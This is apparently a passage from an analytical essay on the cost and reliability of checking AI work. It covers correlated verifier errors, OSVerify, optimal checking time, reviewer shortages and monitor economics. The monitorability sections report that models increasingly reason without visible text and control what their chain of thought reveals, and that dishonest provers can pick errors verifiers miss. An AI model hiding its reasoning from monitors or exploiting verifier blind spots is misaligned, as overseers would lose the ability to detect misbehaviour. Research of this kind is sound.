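These reviewers look the same after one round of checking. The formula mᵏ describes only the reviewer in the first column. If some errors are harder to notice than others, the true miss rate is always higher than mᵏ. For the reviewer who always misses the same half, no amount of money lowers the miss rate to 10 percent, so the cost of reaching it is undefined.

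Hiring different people helps only if they overlook different things. Two lawyers who learned from the same standard contracts may both miss an unusual definition. An AI model has the same knowledge each time it checks a piece of work, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how much repetition helps an AI verifier. They asked a model up to 64 times whether a mathematical solution was correct and rejected the solution if enough of the answers were "no". They set the cutoff so that the verifier rejected at most 5 percent of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, the verifier caught 41.4 percent of wrong solutions with 16 answers per solution and 39.7 percent with 64. On research-level problems, it caught 35.6 percent with either number. Asking more times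 gives a more precise estimate of the model's rejection rate for a particular solution but doesn't change that rate.

The model also repeatedly rejected some valid work. Among 100 valid Putnam solutions, at least two failed all 16 checks. These errors rule out a policy of rejecting a solution whenever any check fails. With 16 checks, that policy rejected more than 10 percent of valid solutions on both the Putnam and the research-level problems.

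### One-sided verification

Nie and colleagues wanted to help experts search many AI-written solutions for a few good ones. They define one-sided verification as rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of valid ones. This fixes the false rejection rate and lets the miss rate vary, which makes sense when a wrongly rejected solution could be a lost discovery and an expert will read everything that passes. An overseer trying to prevent harm would more naturally fix the miss rate and then reduce false alarms.

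Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. A proposer splits a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each, with the whole solution in view. A validator then judges each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this judgment up to 16 times per error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator calls any one error serious often enough. Like debate, the system relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

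The comparison with voting is unusually fair because Nie and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget, about 128,000 tokens per solution, and the same 5 percent limit on false rejections. The last column of the table adds an invented assumption that one solution in 100 is valid and that the verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of the valid ones.

| Method | Wrong Putnam solutions caught | Wrong solutions missed, out of 58 | Solutions an expert reads for each valid one found |
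|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 41.4% | 34 | 62 |
| OSVerify | 86.2% | 8 | 15 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 94.8% | 3 | 6 |

At two hours per solution, the expert would spend 124 hours on each discovery with voting and 12 with the trained validator. Someone who compared only the token costs would call the methods equal. (The budget leaves out the cost of training the validator, which belongs in S.)

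These catch rates are somewhat inflated, because Nie and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same solutions they used to score the methods. They also ran a stricter test with the untrained system, choosing the cutoff from 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected two of 50 valid ones. Voting caught none, because the cutoff needed to protect valid solutions was so high that even 16 rejections out of 16 did not reach it.

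The size of the advantage depends on the limit. In the main comparison, which used 16 votes, the untrained OSVerify caught 70.4 percent of wrong Putnam solutions at the 5 percent limit. At a limit of zero, untrained OSVerify and voting both caught none, while the trained version caught 85.8 percent. On another benchmark, Hard2Verify, training made almost no difference.

Nie and colleagues deliberately used older, weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve, but OSVerify has also found errors when using stronger models. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an early draft of a number theory proof that went through twelve rounds of AI review without any reviewer finding an error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of finding that error, all twelve would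 have missed it only once in 4,096 cases. This is a single example, and Liu helped to develop OSVerify, but it suggests that a dozen clean reviews can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

### How long to keep checking

Holding the miss rate equal makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't determine which miss rate the overseer should choose. Lijo's model of checking provides a way to choose one by assigning missed errors a value in minutes.

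A worker receives a draft that has a defect with probability q. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a defect that escapes costs 600 minutes later. Catching a defect therefore saves 590 minutes.

After V minutes, the chance that the draft has a defect the worker would still have missed is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute of checking finds that defect with about a fifth of this probability, so the minute is worth spending only if

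(q × e^(−V/κ) / 5) × 590 > 1.

The worker should stop when the chance of an escaped defect falls to 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the drafts contain defects less often than that to begin with, checking them costs more than it saves.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Miss rate | Drafts that go out with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 minutes | 2.1% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
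| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

A better AI model saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85 percent. As the drafts improve, the worker misses a larger share of the errors because there is less reason to search. An overseer who insisted on the same miss rate for every AI system would therefore spend too much time on the reliable ones. If two systems make errors at different rates, it is better to compare costs at the same rate of escaped defects.

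Before skipping the checks, the worker has to know that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects to be 95 percent confident of this. If each audit took 15 minutes, an invented figure, the work would take 88 hours. Even a model with an error rate of 0.4 percent, less than half the limit, would pass only about one time in four. The result also applies only to the kind of task audited.

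Trusting the model too much makes the work look faster. Suppose the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, which is above 8.5 percent. The worker saves about 12 minutes per draft by checking less and making fewer repairs. But ten times as many defects escape, which adds about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes.

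The model's main weakness is its defect-detection formula, which assumes that each additional minute of checking has the same chance of exposing a remaining defect. This is the same independence assumption as for repeated runs, applied to minutes. If the worker could never recognise half of the defects, then at an error rate of 10 percent, at least 5 percent of drafts would go out with defects however long the worker checked. A better AI model would then also make the finished work more accurate. When Lijo simulated other detection formulas, the exact relationship between error rate and checking time no longer held, but in all 12 comparisons excess trust never made the work slower or more accurate.

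### What the AI reviewer did

Lijo tested parts of the model in his experiment with an AI reviewer of financial briefs. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of lookups per brief, by the time values in its prompt, but the errors it let through added 135 minutes.

Under the model, a reviewer gradually checks more as the error rate rises. The average number of lookups did rise, but hardly any reviews followed this pattern. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, 96 percent of reviews used either no lookups or all nine.

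He also measured the miss rate while limiting the number of lookups. With one lookup, the reviewer missed 68 percent of the wrong figures. If the lookups were independent, it would have missed 31 percent with three and 3 percent with nine, but it missed 52 percent with three and none with nine. The first lookup was the most useful because the reviewer could often guess which line was most suspicious, and nine lookups covered every line in the brief. A single measurement of cost and accuracy would not reveal either pattern.

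The experiment used only one reviewer model and 25 wrong briefs at each limit, so it could show only large effects. Lijo had planted all the errors. With one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89 percent of figures copied from another company but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds of error. Lijo wanted to compare the planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that wrote the drafts made none in 140 briefs. The experiment also couldn't test the prediction that the escape rate stays at a fixed level above zero, because a full check caught everything.

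### Monitors that catch less for the same price

A monitor's miss rate can also change when the monitor stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that monitorability depends on the system being watched as much as on the monitor.

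Much of that evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this text do better than monitors that see only actions. Chain-of-thought monitors depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters and having limited control over what the text reveals, and both conditions are weakening.

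AISI, which tests new models before their release, reported in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are getting weaker (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A fairly long piece of reasoning may therefore leave no trace for a monitor to check.

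AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, had found that models controlled their reasoning much less well than their answers. One of their tasks was to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". In AISI's tests, recent models followed such instructions better than earlier ones, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

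OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can solve harder problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

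These tests measure abilities, and OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can leave something out when a tester asks may not do so in ordinary use, and AISI gave no figures for how often that happens. But the ability matters most when a model has a reason to hide something, and those are the cases an overseer worries about.

A monitor can miss more misbehaviour without its price per transcript rising. Suppose a monitor costs ten cents per transcript, one transcript in 1,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 90 percent of those cases. Each case caught then costs about $111. If newer AI systems reveal less and the catch rate falls to 60 percent, the monitor still costs ten cents per transcript, but each case caught costs about $167 and the monitor misses four times as many. The price per transcript might even fall, since the monitor has less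 to read when a model writes less reasoning.

An overseer who noticed the decline could use more computing on each transcript. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor catches more as it uses more computing, and that it improves faster when it can see the chain of thought. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, extra computing will probably help less, so reaching a given miss rate will take more of it. Asking the model follow-up questions about what it did also helped the monitor, but the computing used to generate the model's answers belongs in P.

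An overseer who relied on an outdated error rate would check too little, which is the mistake in Lijo's model. This mistake is easy to make because a monitor's own records don't show what it missed. When AISI used a monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it estimated the miss rate from examples people had found by hand and treated its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### Comparing costs on work meant to deceive

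The simplest fair way to compare two checks is to adjust them until they miss the same share of errors, with the same rate of false rejections, and then compare their costs. If nobody knows yet which miss rate will be needed, it is better to measure each check at several levels of spending and plot its miss rate against spending.

Suppose check A reaches a miss rate of 20 percent for $2 and 10 percent for $20, while check B reaches them for $8 and $10. A costs a quarter as much as B at 20 percent but twice as much at 10 percent, so each vendor could truthfully claim to sell the cheaper check by choosing which miss rate to compare. A curve of cost against miss rate would show both results. It would also show when a check stops improving, as voting did after 16 votes, and cannot reach the required miss rate at any price.

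The choice of incorrect work for the test matters just as much. Accidental errors vary in how easy they are to catch, but a dishonest prover can choose the kind that the verifier tends to miss. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5 to 23 percent, depending on how the misbehaviour used to test it was produced.

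The reviewer who misses half of all errors 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time has an average miss rate of 50 percent. Someone who measured that average and assumed that checks were independent would expect seven checks to bring the miss rate below 1 percent. If a dishonest prover always used the harder kind of error, it would take 44 checks, so the true cost would be more than six times the estimate.

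## Which resource runs out first as AI work grows

Any comparison of two checks reflects the models, prices and workload at the time it was made. A scheme that takes an hour of reviewer time per item may be feasible this year and impossible in three years, even with the same scheme and staff, because the reviewers may have far more items to check.

Let N be the number of items that AI systems produce this year, H the total hours that reviewers have, and g the factor by which output grows each year. After t years, the time available for each item is

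H / (N × gᵗ).

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If output grows at that rate while total review time stays fixed, an item that gets an hour of review now would get 13 minutes after one year, just under three minutes after two and 37 seconds after three. Reviewers who still spent an hour on each item could by then check one in 97.

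Hiring changes this very little. A company that added 10 percent more reviewers every year would have 49 seconds per item instead of 37 after three years. To keep a full hour per item, a team of ten would have to grow to about 970.

The model assumes that growth means more items of the same kind, so 97 times as many circuits take the judge 97 times as much reading. If each item became larger instead, debate's logarithmic query bounds would help a great deal, because a circuit 97 times as large adds only about seven bits to the judge's reading.

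### What the 4.6 measures

Li, of Epoch AI, combined data on chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. The index grew faster than raw computing capacity, which grew only 2.6-fold when counted in 8-bit operations, because the index also covers memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Generating text one token at a time often involves waiting for data from memory, so faster arithmetic alone doesn't speed it up much.

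Capacity is only a rough upper limit on work, because some chips train models or sit idle, and much of what an agent writes, such as discarded drafts, never needs a separate review. The computing needed for each item can also grow. If it doubled every year, 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity would yield only 2.3 times as many items each year, and reviewers would still have almost five minutes per item after three years. More efficient models would raise the number of items, because they do the same work with less computing.

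Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) used a different method and arrived at a lower rate. It projected that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, would grow 3.4-fold a year. Use of AI has grown faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. The table shows how each rate would affect an hour of review.

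| Growth per year | Based on | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | raw computing capacity | 23 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 3.4-fold | projected token capacity | 18 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 4.6-fold | capacity to run agents | 13 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 10-fold | tokens processed | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

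The choice of rate affects when reviewers run short of time more than whether they do. An hour of review time shrinks to less than a minute in under two years at the fastest rate and in a little over four at the slowest. The tenfold rate may understate the time reviewers will have, because it is based on tokens rather than finished work, and a task can take more tokens than it used to.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips the projected supply of fast memory from 2025 through 2027 would allow, and how much work AI agents could do on them. Agents using the best current models, running day and night on those chips, would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If all of them did nothing but review the agents' work, they would have 9 to 43 minutes for each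 hour an agent worked. With a cheaper model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion workers, which would reduce the review time to 45 seconds per agent hour.

OpenAI found on GDPval that checking work took 27 percent as long as doing it. At that ratio, 100 million reviewers could check the work of about 370 million people. That number is near the middle of the range for the best models, so a shortage of reviewers is less certain than it appears from the growth table. But agents often work faster than people, and the reviewers would have no time for anything else.

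Customers may also not want that much AI work. If leading AI companies keep growing at their recent pace, their annual revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculated that the planned hardware would imply revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. If customers spend only $1 trillion, many of the agents will be idle and reviewers will have less to check.

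### An economy short of checkers

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking limits the growth of the whole economy. In their model, the cost to automate a task, c_A, falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result, c_H, depends on people's time and experience, and on how long it takes to see whether the work was good. More computing power does little to reduce either the human input or the delay. People have a limited number of hours, so agents can do more and more work that nobody has time to check.

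The two costs divide tasks into four groups. Catalini and colleagues place work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify in a "safe industrial zone", and work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a "runaway risk zone". People keep doing the tasks that are hard to automate, whether or not anyone can check them.

In an example with invented figures, a market report is worth $200 to a company. An AI system can write it for $300, and checking it takes two and a half hours at $100 an hour, so the company does without the report. If the cost of writing falls by a factor of 4.6 each year and the cost of checking stays the same, the report costs $65 to write after one year and about $3 after three, but checking it still costs $250, which is more than the report is worth.

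The company can now gain almost $200 by using the report unchecked. If one report in ten contains an error that costs somebody $5,000, the expected harm is $500 per report. That is more than the gain, so the company would not use the report unchecked if it bore the harm itself, but it would if its customers bore it. Catalini and colleagues call such hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality and want liability rules that make companies pay for it.

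They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work stops training its future reviewers. In the growth model, losing 5 percent of reviewers every year would make little difference at first, reducing 37 seconds to 32. The loss could matter much more over ten or twenty years, because a company can't quickly replace an expert who takes that long to train.

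The main conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If one cost falls exponentially towards zero and the other can't fall below some floor, the gap between them has to widen. How soon that causes a shortage depends on how high the floor is, which is an empirical question. A method that cut checking from an hour to a minute would only delay the shortage, by about 2.7 years if output grew 4.6-fold a year and about 4.5 years if it grew 2.5-fold, though either is a long time in AI.

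People can also move from doing work to checking it. A professional who stopped doing GDPval tasks and only reviewed them could handle 3.7 times as many. But this gain comes only once, and 4.6-fold annual growth would use it up in about ten months.

A more promising reply is that checking may take so much effort because of the form in which work arrives. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, agrees that checking has become the bottleneck in science but attributes part of the effort to the research paper format. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and turns that structure into prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct it before checking anything.

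Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a map of their claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and the links between them. A reviewer, or an AI model, could then check one link without rereading the paper. Making the blueprint would be extra work for the author once, but it would save every later reader time. Ma has built a prototype, but has not shown how many minutes it saves. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the result is new or important.

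### Signs of strain

Scientific publishing already shows some of the pressure that Ma describes. In October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first, because AI had made papers without new results so quick to write. This shifted the work of checking them to journals and conferences. A study reported in *Nature* found that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews at one major AI conference.

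The second figure is harder to interpret because reviewers may have used AI either because they had too many papers or because it was convenient. Either way, a conference that counted reviews would have recorded no shortage.

Mathematicians are also adopting AI quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These are shares of papers, so they don't show how many more papers referees have to read.

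AI use can grow far faster inside an AI company than the worldwide average. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If the amount of code needing review grew at that rate, an hour of review per change would shrink to 56 seconds in six months. Spending is an imperfect proxy for the amount of code, since a researcher can spend twice as much on one change. Monthly doubling also can't last for long. But a company could still run short of reviewers years before the rest of the economy.

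Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments is a clearer case than any of these. The work stopped because people could not vet the environments quickly enough.

Ma gives two reasons why better AI may not relieve the pressure. First, anyone who profits from plausible papers can keep using an unreliable model, however good the best ones become. Second, better writing tools let one person produce many more papers, while somebody has to apply better checking tools to each paper separately. The first reason is convincing. The second is weaker, because a model also has to write each paper separately. If an AI model can check a paper with less computing than it took to write, a fall in the price of computing helps the checker as well.

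### How fast AI checking gets cheaper

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks. Scoring 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The decline slows over time, from 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches a score to about 32 percent a quarter two years later.

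Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Across more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, prices adjusted for model quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Without that adjustment, the price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year. Over the period he could measure, the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens.

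These results differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye assume a buyer who wants a fixed score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Zhu's index describes the market as a whole and is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When he left out benchmarks the models might have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year.

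How fast an overseer's costs fall may depend on what it checks. A company that checks the same kind of invoice every year can keep moving to cheaper models, so its costs could fall almost as fast as Roodman and Bye's. But checking the newest AI system's research probably requires a new and expensive checker each time, so the cost per check may not fall at all. In a comment on their article, a reader called Mira similarly predicted that the price of trustworthy work, including retries, verifiers and a human signature, would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

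Computing power could also run short before reviewers do. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the latest Nvidia chips could produce with a large open model, and how many the world's programmers would need if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. For requests of moderate length, the chips could supply about 6 billion tokens a second, and the programmers would need between 200 million and 4 billion. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand will overtake supply in five months to three years. For the longest requests, which are typical of agents, the top of the demand range is already eight times the supply. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the supply estimate covers only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

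A computing shortage would slow AI output, but if output still grew 3.4-fold a year and total human review time stayed fixed, an hour of review per task would shrink to a minute and a half in three years. The shortage would also raise the cost of schemes that use a lot of computing to save human time, though they might still be worth using. A company that gave half of its computing capacity to AI checkers would halve its output, putting it about seven months behind at that growth rate.

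### Where the last human check goes

If AI systems take over most of the reviewing, people might check only the cases that an AI reviewer refers to them. If the reviewer refers one item in 20 and each takes an hour, people spend an average of three minutes per item instead of an hour. But if the number of items grows 4.6-fold a year, the total hours people spend will return to the original level in about two years. To keep the total from rising further, the AI reviewer would have to refer an ever smaller share, and its miss rate would have to be low enough to justify this.

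A random sample needn't grow with output to limit the defect rate. In Lijo's calculation, finding no defects in 352 sampled drafts is enough to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.85 percent of all drafts have one, whether there are 10,000 drafts or a million. The audit therefore takes the same number of hours as output grows, but at a constant defect rate the harm increases. At 0.85 percent, 10,000 drafts contain 85 defects. After three years of 4.6-fold annual growth, there would be about 973,000 drafts and 8,300 defects. To be equally confident that the total was still at most 85, people would have to audit about 34,000 drafts, so the sample would have to grow as fast as the output. Sampling is also of little use against a failure so harmful that even one case is unacceptable.

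In research, a constant miss rate can do even more damage. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, modelled an AI system that generates possible discoveries, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. Let M be the share of candidates that are correct and new, r the probability that one of these passes, U the share that are wrong, and m the miss rate. The system gains more discoveries than errors only if

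m × U < r × M.

Suppose 80 percent of candidates are wrong, and the check passes 1 percent of the wrong ones and 95 percent of the correct ones. When one candidate in ten is a new discovery, the check passes 950 discoveries and 80 errors out of 10,000 candidates. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only one candidate in 1,000 is new, it passes about ten discoveries and the same 80 errors. It would have to pass fewer than 0.12 percent of wrong candidates for discoveries to outnumber errors again.

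The number of candidates to check rises as well. If the remaining discoveries become rarer according to a power law, the number of candidates needed for D discoveries grows in proportion to D^α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 1.5, ten times as many discoveries require about 32 times as many candidates. Computer-checked proofs largely avoid the first problem because the kernel's miss rate for errors of logic is close to zero, but the kernel still has to check every candidate.

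Some human work moves to the beginning of a task. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to adopt a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. Avestimehr and colleagues add that when an AI system keeps returning to familiar ideas, people can be especially useful by directing it towards ideas it would almost never generate.

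How much human time this saves depends on how often people can reuse a specification. A bank's experts might spend 200 hours on the rules for a payment program and then use the program for a billion payments. If AI systems make 97 times as many payments with it, the experts' hours don't change. But if AI systems write 97 times as many programs, each with its own rules, people have 97 times as many specifications to review, so the human checking shifts to the specifications without shrinking. Formalised economics papers are similar, because each brings its own definitions.

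I think the need for human checking will shrink a great deal in routine work, but in research and software design, where much of the value comes from doing something new, it will mostly move from checking the work to checking the specifications. Better AI reviewers could help people find mistakes in specifications too, but someone still has to know what each specification is meant to achieve.

### Which figures need a new date

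Big-O growth rates don't change from year to year, so an overseer only has to reconsider whether AI tasks are getting larger or more numerous.

An operation count stays useful much longer if it counts human judgments rather than tokens. Zhu's finding means last year's count of tokens per task may be far too low for a newer model.

Wall-clock figures can go out of date even if nobody changes the check. If work grows 4.6-fold a year, reviewers who are busy 80 percent of the time will have no spare capacity in less than eight weeks, after which the queue will grow every day. The time before an action such as a bank transfer becomes irreversible is more stable, because it depends on the action and doesn't change when AI gets cheaper.

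V in human-hours is fairly stable as long as the work and the miss rate stay similar. D is less stable because GDPval's 404 minutes is the time a professional takes to do the whole task, and fewer professionals will work that way each year. If a professional with AI help needs only 150 minutes, a 109-minute review saves much less time than it would if the task took 404. The hours available per item also need to be updated every year, since they can shrink 4.6-fold while V stays the same.

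Dollar figures go out of date fastest. In the earlier software review example, the panel of AI reviewers cost $78.90 per change and the notes cost $51.04, with no caching. If the price of AI fell 13-fold in a year and wages stayed the same, the panel would become cheaper than the notes after about 11 weeks. By the end of the year, the panel would cost about $16 and the notes about $49. If AI prices only halved each year, as in Zhu's quality-adjusted index, the panel would take about nine months to become cheaper. If the price per completed task stayed flat, the notes would stay cheaper.
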